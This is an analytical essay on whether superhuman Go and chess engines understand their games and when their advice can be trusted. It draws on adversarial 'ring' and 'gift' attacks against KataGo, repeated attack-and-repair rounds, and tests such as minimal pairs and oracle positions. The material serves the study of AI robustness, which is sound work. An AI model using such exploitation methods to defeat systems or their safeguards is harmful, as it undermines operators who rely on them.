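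The rules of Go determine whether a group has any liberties left, and a group with none is removed from the board. The rules of chess likewise determine whether a king is in check and whether a piece is pinned, meaning that it can't move without exposing its own king. An engine that gets such a fact wrong has made an error rather than found a deeper insight, however strong it is otherwise.

Some facts about a Go position, such as whether a ring of stones can survive, take a long calculation to establish, but the rules still determine them. KataGo's confidence that a doomed ring will survive is therefore a mistake, not an unfamiliar style of play.

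Good play often combines the two. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice contradicted the summary about piece values, but it depended on a fact about the pawn on h6. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives a smaller example. When a white rook is on b3 with a white pawn behind it on b2, the network plays a pawn to b4 to trap the rook. Without the pawn on b2, the rook could retreat, and the network no longer tries to trap it. The network applies the concept of a trapped piece correctly in both positions, but one pair of positions can't show that the concept is robust.

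All six concepts in the Chess960 study are summaries of a position. Even if the network lost them in its late layers or in shuffled positions, that wouldn't show that the loss makes it play worse. Facts determined by the rules would make a better test. A short program could label pins, undefended pieces and threats of checkmate in millions of Chess960 positions, which would avoid the small sample and the doubtful labels.

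Mészáros and colleagues tested whether their network chose legal moves on unfamiliar boards. They removed boards with extra pieces, such as three white queens, from its training data, then gave it 1,000 puzzles with such boards. It chose a legal move in 99.6% of them. All four illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, and 342 of the puzzles had a pin on the board. The network's concept of a pin therefore carried over to these boards nearly every time. The four illegal moves are errors on any view of chess, because they break its rules.

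In the AlphaZero study, the engine departed from human summaries, and it may well be right to do so because it is the stronger player. But the study's filters don't distinguish new insights from shared mistakes, because the student network learns to agree with AlphaZero and the grandmasters are scored on agreement with it. Suppose researchers applied the method to KataGo and found a vector for its tendency to evaluate large rings as safe. A weaker network could learn this error from examples, and the vector could pass the novelty filter, since people rarely build such rings. The error would then be classed as knowledge that humans lack. To help separate insights from mistakes, researchers could play the puzzle positions out against a different strong engine, or check them with an exact solver where the board is simple enough.

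## Does playing better than humans imply understanding?

KataGo plays Go better than any person, yet it can rate a doomed ring of stones as safe until a move or two before the capture. People disagree about whether KataGo understands Go because they mean different things by "understand". Some count success over a wide enough range of positions as understanding, while others also require a player to grasp why a position is won and what would change the result. A compromise is to ask about one concept at a time, so that an engine could understand material but not encirclement.

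Most recent writing on the question is about language models. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a poll of 480 researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The views are easier to compare in Go, because the rules determine which answers are right.

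### Success as understanding

The argument that success is enough has four steps:

1. A person who answers correctly over a wide range of questions about a subject understands it.
2. The same test should apply to machines.
3. KataGo chooses better moves than any person over a wide range of Go positions.
4. So KataGo understands Go.

Teachers can't see into a pupil's head, so they ask varied questions and judge the answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a similar approach, a framework that tests understanding through questions, answers and explanations and lets the tester choose which ones to use.

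The argument depends on what counts as a wide range of questions. If the questions are positions from ordinary games, KataGo passes easily, since rings are rare. If they include every legal position, KataGo fails, but so does every person. The range that a strong human player covers seems like a fair standard, and it counts against KataGo, because a strong player's competence extends to rings and KataGo's doesn't.

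### Why winning is good evidence about people

A person who beats a Go professional almost certainly understands capture. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we can infer understanding from performance in people but not in machines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

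They treat a concept as a rule that sorts cases into valid and invalid. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the correct verdict on case *x*, and let *f* be the verdicts that a particular person would give. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so *f* belongs to a fairly small set, 𝓕<sub>h</sub>. A good exam is a short list of cases *S*, which the researchers call a keystone, chosen so that

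$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

In words, any person who gets the exam cases right gets all the others right too. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it. But a machine's verdicts may lie outside 𝓕<sub>h</sub>, so it can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the Potemkin story.

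Liberty counting shows how this could happen in Go. A beginner who mistakenly counts diagonal points will say that a lone stone in the centre has eight liberties instead of four, so an examiner would catch the error with the first question. The running count described earlier is correct for a lone stone (four), a pair (six) and a straight row of three (eight). It goes wrong only when the stones form a large ring, and an examiner who had taught only people would have no reason to ask about that.

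Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example, and they misclassified about 27.5% of examples, compared with half for random guessing. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study also relies on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it, but many students can recite definitions they can't apply.

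Beating professionals at Go is a much harder test of understanding than reciting a definition. Before engines, it was also a reliable one, because nobody reached that level while regularly losing large groups that a club player would save. KataGo can beat professionals without the human concept of when a group is in danger, so its wins aren't the evidence of understanding that they would be for a person.

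### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "competence without comprehension" to describe skilled behaviour in creatures and machines that don't understand why it works. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds without a plan of the finished structure.

Mitchell and Krakauer say such competence may lack concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of what causes what. In their account, human understanding rests on these models. They compare the growth of understanding to the progress of astronomy from Ptolemy's circles upon circles, through Kepler's ellipses, to Newton's short causal account based on gravity. Ptolemy's system also made predictions, but it didn't explain why the planets move as they do. Some philosophers treat explanation or compression as the test of understanding. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) cites two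 examples, Strevens's *No Understanding Without Explanation* (2013) and Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019).

Applied to rings, the argument runs as follows:

1. A player who understands why a group is lost can tell which changes to the position would save it and which would make no difference.
2. KataGo's judgement of a ring changes with a detail that makes no difference.
3. So KataGo doesn't understand why such a ring is lost.

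An ordinary capturing race illustrates the first step. Suppose a black group has twelve liberties and a white group has ten, they share no liberties, neither has an eye, and neither can escape. Black wins even if White moves first, because Black fills the last white liberty on its tenth move, when the black group still has two left. A player who understands the race can compare the two numbers instead of reading out twenty moves. They also know that three more liberties for White would reverse the result, and that changing the black group's shape would not matter if it kept twelve liberties.

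David Wu's edited positions support the second step. When he broke the loop, KataGo stopped misjudging the position, even when the fight stayed much the same. Loops do sometimes matter, as in the two-headed dragon, but the argument rests only on positions where the loop was irrelevant.

The argument doesn't show that all of KataGo's skill comes from shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case where that conclusion was justified. The language model BERT came close to human scores on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then found that certain words, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they removed this cue from the test, BERT did no better than guessing, so the shortcut explained nearly all its success. KataGo, however, remains stronger than any human on boards without rings.

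Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether this kind of success might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding, and mention AlphaZero as a possible example. That idea fits AlphaZero's queen sacrifice better than KataGo's judgement of rings, which was false.

### One concept at a time

Asking whether an engine understands a whole game may be too coarse. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and divided strategic reasoning into nine stages, from representing the board, through assessing the situation, calculating and planning, to explaining a move and judging one's own confidence. They warn that a strong move is not necessarily evidence of planning, and they didn't accept good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead when they classified the studies. Most of the studies concern assessment, evaluation and the choice of moves,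 and few examine explicit planning or confidence.

These stages help locate KataGo's error. It represents the board correctly but misjudges the ring and is far too confident in that judgement. An engine can therefore choose moves at a superhuman level while failing at one kind of assessment and at estimating how reliable that assessment is.

This approach can become too generous, because any failure can count as one more missing piece. A pupil who adds correctly except when a sum requires carrying has learned a different procedure that agrees with addition on easy sums, rather than addition with one piece missing. Similarly, liberties and eyes work the same way for groups of every shape, so KataGo's failure on rings may mean that it has a different concept, which agrees with capture on ordinary groups.

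*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities in early 2023. KataGo might almost have the human concepts, with one or two bugs that training against attacks could remove, or it might have so many misjudgements that a new adversary could always find another. The results of later repairs fit the second possibility better, since new kinds of ring kept working and the gift attack exploited a different weakness. But they don't show that there will always be another weakness to find, and some of the new attacks failed against deep search.

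The post also counts the failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts fit the world best. The evidence from games is mixed. AlphaZero learned piece values close to the textbook ones without seeing a human game, but several Go engines misjudged rings in the same way.

### Missing knowledge or a limit on using it

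A failure doesn't always mean knowledge is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does (performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped despite knowing the grammar, whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

To tell whether a failure comes from a lack of understanding or from some other obstacle, researchers remove the obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Babies drop toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. In experiments that require only watching, babies look longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall. Chimpanzees might fail to speak because they can't learn a language or merely because they have the wrong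 vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee among people and taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

With more search, the Go engine KataGo found the right move in most of the shorter traps, but a billion visits didn't help in any of the five hardest positions. Its success in the shorter traps may not show understanding, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an engine with unlimited search would never make a mistake even if its network were very poor. The amount of search it needs therefore matters as much as whether it finds the move. A person can count the liberties of a large group in seconds, while KataGo needed hundreds of thousands of visits for some traps that closed in three moves.

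Task demands unrelated to the ability being tested can also hide what a system can do, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes for language models. This is unlikely to explain KataGo's failures, because its task is to place stones on a Go board, which is what it trained to do.

Another objection is that the engine consists of its network and its search, so a bad estimate by the network is like a player's first impression. That is a good reason to ignore losses by KataGo without search. But KataGo with search still lost most of its games to the ring adversary at ten million visits a move, so search didn't correct the estimate in time. So the failure looks more like the chimpanzee's than the baby's, at least for the deeper traps.

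### People have blind spots too

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Critics complain that neural networks need too much data, fail on adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool them), can't be interpreted and exploit loopholes in their rewards. Buckner argues that people share many of these faults. In Go, an example of the bias would be assuming that any beginner could save the rings KataGo loses, which nobody has tested.

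A sharper objection is that no one has ever trained an adversary against a frozen human. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader imagined a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times. The reader thought it would be borderline to say that an attacker who found a winning trick this way had beaten Carlsen.

Nobody can run this experiment on a human player. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, and Buckner estimates that Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. To provide the same training, a human opponent would have to play at least twenty lifetimes' worth of games without ever learning from a loss.

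Losing to a specially trained opponent doesn't by itself prove a lack of understanding. A professional who couldn't learn from losses would probably have weaknesses too, and some might look silly. People may also be more susceptible to adversarial images than researchers once assumed. Tseng and colleagues call this an open question and cite a 2023 study in which subtle changes to images influenced both people and machines.

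One better reason to single out the ring error is that it is hard to correct. Tseng and colleagues say the attack is consistent enough that people can easily tell novices how to defend against it. A ring of any size or shape needs two eyes or enough liberties, like any other group. Yet KataGo trained on ring positions for more than a year and still lost most of its games to a new adversary.

Comparing KataGo with a human novice isn't entirely fair, because the novice gets an explanation in words and already has the concepts the explanation uses, while KataGo has to work out the rule from examples. No one has measured how well novices defend after one lesson, either. The evidence supports the narrower claim that KataGo didn't learn the general rule from the examples it received.

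Another reason is that the rules determine the right answer. The opponent captures the ring and removes it from the board, so we can't defend the engine's verdict as Buckner defends some verdicts on adversarial images, by arguing that they may be correct even when people disagree.

All strong Go players, human or machine, make mistakes. Most of a professional's mistakes happen in positions that are hard to calculate, or are slips the player recognises afterwards. KataGo, however, repeatedly makes the ring error in positions where a much weaker player can see what is wrong.

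People can also avoid an attack for bad reasons. Tseng and colleagues mention beginners who rush to capture stones that are already dead. These moves are wasted in an ordinary game, but they remove stones that an adversary could use later. As beginners improve, they stop making such moves and lose the protection. Resisting an attack therefore doesn't prove understanding any more than skill in ordinary play does.

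### Does KataGo deserve the word "superhuman"?

Engines are usually called superhuman because of their match results. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the superhuman level to an AlphaGo victory in May 2017. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects this use of the word. It defines a superhuman player as one that people can't beat, and people have now beaten the best engines.

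The post originally described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that mathematicians call a game solved only when they know its result under perfect play, which nobody ever knew for Go. The author then changed the title.

Another commenter argued that the people who beat KataGo were only carrying out a strategy a computer had found with a great deal of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. In the author's view, the score of the match is what matters.

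Even so, the post tells most readers that they probably couldn't beat KataGo. It puts Kellin Pelrine, who won without computer help during play, at about the level of an international master in chess. The claim that amateurs can beat KataGo is therefore true, but it is easy to misread as meaning that most amateurs can.

Tseng and colleagues' human-robust standard is stricter than match results because it requires an engine to be consistently superhuman. Under this standard, an all-knowing observer picks the moments when a person of ordinary skill takes over. Every engine they tested failed to meet it.

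The observer's help is substantial, though, because a winning move is much easier to find when you know one exists, as in a chess puzzle. Professionals who blunder when short of time might fail the same test if an amateur could step in at the right moment. The test is more useful for finding errors that ordinary skill would prevent than for ranking players.

Adam Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now writes "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go engines superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. These descriptions fit the evidence better than simply calling the engines superhuman or not superhuman. Without a qualification, "superhuman" suggests that an engine can do everything a good player can.

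### Which claims about understanding survive

Whether KataGo understands Go depends on the definition. The table applies five definitions to the KataGo networks that researchers have attacked.

| What understanding requires | Verdict on KataGo |
|---|---|
| Strong results in ordinary games | It understands Go |
| Correct judgement in every legal position | It doesn't, and neither does any person |
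| Grasping why a position is won and what would change that | Not for large rings; largely untested for other concepts |
| Explaining a judgement in words | It doesn't, with or without the ring failure |
| Having experiences or a mind | No Go result can decide this |

The last row reflects a view Mitchell and Krakauer describe, that it is a category error to attribute understanding to systems that lack experience.

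Under any of these definitions, an engine can beat the best humans without having every concept a club player has, as KataGo does. It is also no longer plausible that the attacked networks have the ordinary concept of a capturable group and only occasionally misapply it. They lose ring-shaped groups in most games against an opponent who targets them, often even after long search or extra training.

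Strong engines do more than memorise or follow shallow tricks, although the best evidence for this comes from chess. Mészáros and colleagues tested a network that respected nearly every pin on boards unlike any in its training, and in difficult puzzles Leela's choice of move depends partly on moves that come later.

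## When a superhuman specialist can be relied on

A player who wants to know whether KataGo's advice is right doesn't have to decide whether the engine understands Go. People usually trust KataGo because of its record, which is strong evidence for some beliefs about the engine and very weak evidence for others.

### What a record is evidence of

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice might use the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, or past success. Goldman thinks past success may be the best of these.

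Goldman argues that novices who can't answer a question themselves can sometimes still judge an expert's answer, because some answers become easy to check later. Ordinary people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a beginner can't tell whether KataGo's 60th move is good, but anyone can count the points once the game ends. Luck can't explain a long run of wins, since the engine chooses among hundreds of places to play over a hundred or more moves.

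However, a match result shows only that KataGo's moves, taken together, beat that kind of opponent. It doesn't confirm each judgement along the way, such as "this group is safe", because the opponent never tests most of them. Goldman also distinguishes skilled performers, such as violinists and billiards players, from people who are experts because of what they know. KataGo earned its record as a performer, but people who study with it use it as a source of knowledge. An expert of that kind must also be able to answer new questions in the field, and a large ring is a new question for KataGo.

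With computers there is the further problem that nobody can follow all the steps. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, discuss this for scientific simulations. Their answer builds on Goldman's earlier theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A user can be justified in believing a simulation's results without checking every step, provided that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

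- tests that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- the past successes and failures of the methods used
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own and the formal tests stronger. They also require reasons to think each source is reliable. For a win rate, that means asking whether the games behind it resemble the situation in which someone wants to use the engine.

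### Reliable over which cases?

Every success rate covers some set of cases, which statisticians call the reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, which covers cases close to the one in question.

Suppose an engine correctly judges whether a large group will survive in 99.9% of ordinary positions, but in only 30% of positions with an unsettled ring. If such rings appear in one position in 20,000, the engine's overall accuracy still rounds to 99.9%. A user with an unsettled ring on the board should nevertheless expect the engine to be right only 30% of the time.

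The class can also be too narrow. If it contains only the position on the board, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the user can't know which without already knowing the answer. The most useful class is the narrowest one that the user can recognise and that someone has tested, such as "large rings without two eyes". "Positions that KataGo gets wrong" doesn't qualify, because the user can't recognise such a position in advance.

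The reliability of KataGo's win estimates also depends on the opponent and how the position arose. In ordinary play, KataGo nearly always wins when it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, but it also typically gave estimates that high in games it lost to the ring adversary.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a single serious enough error can justify withdrawing trust in an algorithm, even when such errors are too rare to change its success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) proposes a milder response. The user should run the algorithm again under similar conditions, and if the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. When an algorithm fails because conditions have changed, the user should suspend trust only under those conditions. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that works well until people start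 wearing masks.

KataGo's errors about rings are systematic, since the adversary beat the unrepaired engine repeatedly. By Durán's rule, a player would stop relying on KataGo's verdicts about rings but keep relying on it for ordinary positions. This fits the evidence better than rejecting the engine altogether, but the rule has two limits in Go. First, a network with fixed settings may give the same answer every time it sees a position, whether the error is a fluke or part of a pattern, so the tester has to vary the position. Second, users can suspend trust only for conditions that somebody has identified, and nobody had identified the gift attack before Tseng and colleagues trained the program that uses it.

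### Studying with KataGo and competing with it

The table compares two uses of the same engine.

| | A professional reviews a game with KataGo | KataGo plays strangers online for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers the game | Two players trying to play well | An opponent who may know the ring attack |
| What happens to KataGo's move | The professional thinks about it | It goes straight on the board |
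| Cost of a bad move | A few wasted minutes | Possibly the game |
| Independent check | The professional can play the line out or count liberties | None, unless the operator adds one |

Professionals are therefore right to study with KataGo even though amateurs can beat it with a trick. They mostly look at positions from ordinary games, where large unsettled rings of stones are very rare. They can undo a suggested move that turns out badly, and they are strong enough to notice a group without eyes. They should be more careful with close endgames, because KataGo missed the winning move in many of the endgame puzzles that Husna and Müller checked with an exact solver.

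The operator of the online bot has none of this protection. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce their attacks on the repaired networks, so an attacker doesn't need a computer during the game. Final actions need particular care, as KataGo's premature passes showed. A simple rule stopped them, but it also made KataGo play on in games that were already over.

### What players learn from engines

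Players have changed how they play since engines became strong. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured the change in professional games from 1980 to 2026 in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), using about 150 games for each four-year period. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. If the predictions for many groups and open areas changed together, the position had high "tension", meaning that a move in one place affected several others.

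Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, it has been close to the tension in games played by the engine Leela Zero.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from AI, and the peak just after AlphaGo's victory supports that. But the rise began eight years earlier, when Go programs were much weaker than professionals, so engines may not fully explain it. Higher tension doesn't mean better play, because beginners' games and random moves score even higher. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle game, while the engines' stayed low. Players seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as engines do.

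Cerioli and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, which link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. They warn that learners may copy an engine without reasoning for themselves. A player who does this gives up the independent judgement that makes studying with KataGo safe. *AI Finds A Way* is more optimistic, because models can now explain their moves in English. Students can then examine the reasoning behind a move, although a fluent explanation of why a doomed ring is safe would make the error more convincing. Neither work tests whether players also pick up the engines' mistakes.

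### Why a second engine is a weak check

Asking another engine is an obvious precaution, but its agreement adds no evidence if it is just as likely to agree when the first engine is wrong as when it is right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are no more evidence than the guru alone. A second source can add nothing even if it doesn't always copy the first.

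Let *H* be the claim that a ring is safe, *X* the event that engine X rates it safe, and *Y* the event that engine Y does too. The odds of *H* after hearing both are

$$\frac{P(H\mid X,Y)}{P(\neg H\mid X,Y)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

Suppose half of such rings are safe. Engine X classifies 95% of the safe rings as safe, but also 90% of the doomed ones. A "safe" verdict from X therefore multiplies the odds that the ring is safe by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance from 50% to 51%. Engine Y was trained in the same way and gives the same verdict as X 95% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Agreement from this second superhuman engine therefore adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 51%. If an independent method that is right 99% of the time also classifies the ring as safe, the chance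 rises to 99%.

Real Go engines are closer to the first case, since several misjudge rings as KataGo does. Goldman suggests that if someone has proven expertise, the people they train probably have similar expertise. By the same reasoning, engines that learn in the same way probably share blind spots.

Agreement between engines is more informative in ordinary positions. Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's ownership predictions against Leela Zero's to make sure their results didn't depend on the quirks of one engine. This check is reasonable for professional games, where large rings almost never matter.

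Agreement between models, Durán and Formanek's second source of evidence, also requires models that differ in structure, not only in settings. Even that may not be enough, since the transformer engine of Tseng and colleagues had a different structure and still misjudged rings. The important question is whether the second method could make the same mistake for the same reason.

A flood fill, the short procedure that counts a group's liberties stone by stone, doesn't learn from examples, and a programmer can prove that it works for groups of every shape. But a liberty count alone doesn't settle whether a ring is safe, and KataGo's input already marks exactly which groups have one, two or three liberties. A more useful routine would look for large closed loops, count their liberties and those of the enemy groups touching them, and raise an alarm if a loop lacks two clear eyes and the capturing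 race is close. Some loops survive with false eyes, so an alarm wouldn't prove that a loop is in danger, but it would show a person or an exact solver where to look. The routine would miss the gift attack and any other weakness its programmer hadn't thought of.

### When to override the engine

A person who reviews every move may do more harm than good. Suppose an engine plays in 100,000 positions and makes 100 errors. A reviewer corrects 80 of the errors but also replaces 5% of the good moves, or 4,995, with worse ones. Only 1.6% of the reviewer's overrides are right. Including the 20 errors the reviewer misses, the total rises from 100 to 5,015.

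The reviewer is decent at spotting errors, but good moves are so common that even with a low false alarm rate, its false alarms outnumber the real errors it catches. If all errors were equally serious, it would reduce the total only if it overrode fewer than about one in 1,250 good moves.

The same reviewer can be useful in other conditions. In the second row of the table, a hostile opponent has steered the games so that the engine errs in one position in ten. In the third row, the reviewer sees only the 190 positions that an alarm flagged, which contain 90 of the original 100 errors.

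| What the reviewer checks | Engine's errors | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 positions, ordinary play | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 5,015 |
| All 100,000 positions, hostile play | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 6,500 |
| Only the 190 flagged positions, ordinary play | 100 | 72 | 5 | 94% | 33 |

Whether to review the engine's moves also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. In the first row, the reviewer makes 62 wrong overrides for each right one, so reviewing everything helps only if an engine error does more than 62 times as much damage as a needless override. In Go, for example, if a needless override loses one point and a lost ring loses 80, the reviewer saves 6,400 points and loses 4,995.

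A reviewer who knows about the weakness can still make mistakes. In Kellin Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, a reviewer following the rule "never let KataGo make a ring" would have overridden a good move. KataGo's error was failing to protect the ring later.

### The case for trusting the record alone

The override figures are a strong argument for following the engine. For most users, KataGo's record is far better evidence of a move's quality than their own opinion. An amateur who rejects a suggestion because it looks strange will usually be wrong, since strong engines often play strange-looking moves. Inspecting the network wouldn't help much, because nobody can follow its calculations for a whole game.

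People also trust human experts on their records without first looking for their blind spots. Humphreys seems to hold that one serious error is enough to end trust, but Durán doubts that any theory of knowledge could meet that standard. KataGo's record in ordinary play justifies more confidence than any human player's, and a user who cares only about average results over many such games can reasonably follow it every time.

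This argument depends on future cases coming from the same source as past ones, so it doesn't cover an opponent who looks for weaknesses or a verdict on a kind of position that was rare in the test games.

### Tests that add to a win rate

Four kinds of test provide evidence that ordinary matches can't.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | That a detail which shouldn't matter changes the engine's judgement | How often that detail comes up, or how the engine handles pairs nobody tried |
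| Oracle positions | The exact error rate on those positions | The error rate where no exact answer is available |
| A trained adversary | That an opponent can force a failure, and what finding the method costs | That the engine is safe, if the attack fails |
| A renewed attack after each repair | Whether the repair works beyond the attacks used in training | That no other attack remains |

Minimal pairs are easy to make, and they help explain an error that someone has already found. David Wu's edited boards, for example, suggested that the closed loop caused KataGo's misjudgements. Oracle positions give the most reliable numbers, but those numbers depend on which positions are tested. KataGo did far better on Husna and Müller's easier endgame positions than on their puzzles.

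A successful adversary shows that someone can exploit the engine, but a failed one may just have trained badly. In the nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather poorly against the engines they had trained on, which made those engines look safer. The ninth adversary then beat all of those engines, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three weak adversaries got stuck during training and that the engines were no more robust than the last engine.

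A repaired engine needs to be tested against a new adversary as well as further training of the old one. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of these experiments, reports that after the ninth alternating round, an adversary that hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds won more than 60% of its games against the final engine at 256 visits. Training it took about 500 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the unrepaired engine. Deeper search protected the repaired engine from this adversary, so an operator needs to know how much computing an attack takes at the search depth the engine will actually use.

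How much testing is worth doing depends on the use. A professional who studies with KataGo can use oracle positions and minimal pairs to learn which kinds of advice to double-check. Anyone who lets the engine play strangers unsupervised also needs to test it against a newly trained adversary, and to train another after each repair.
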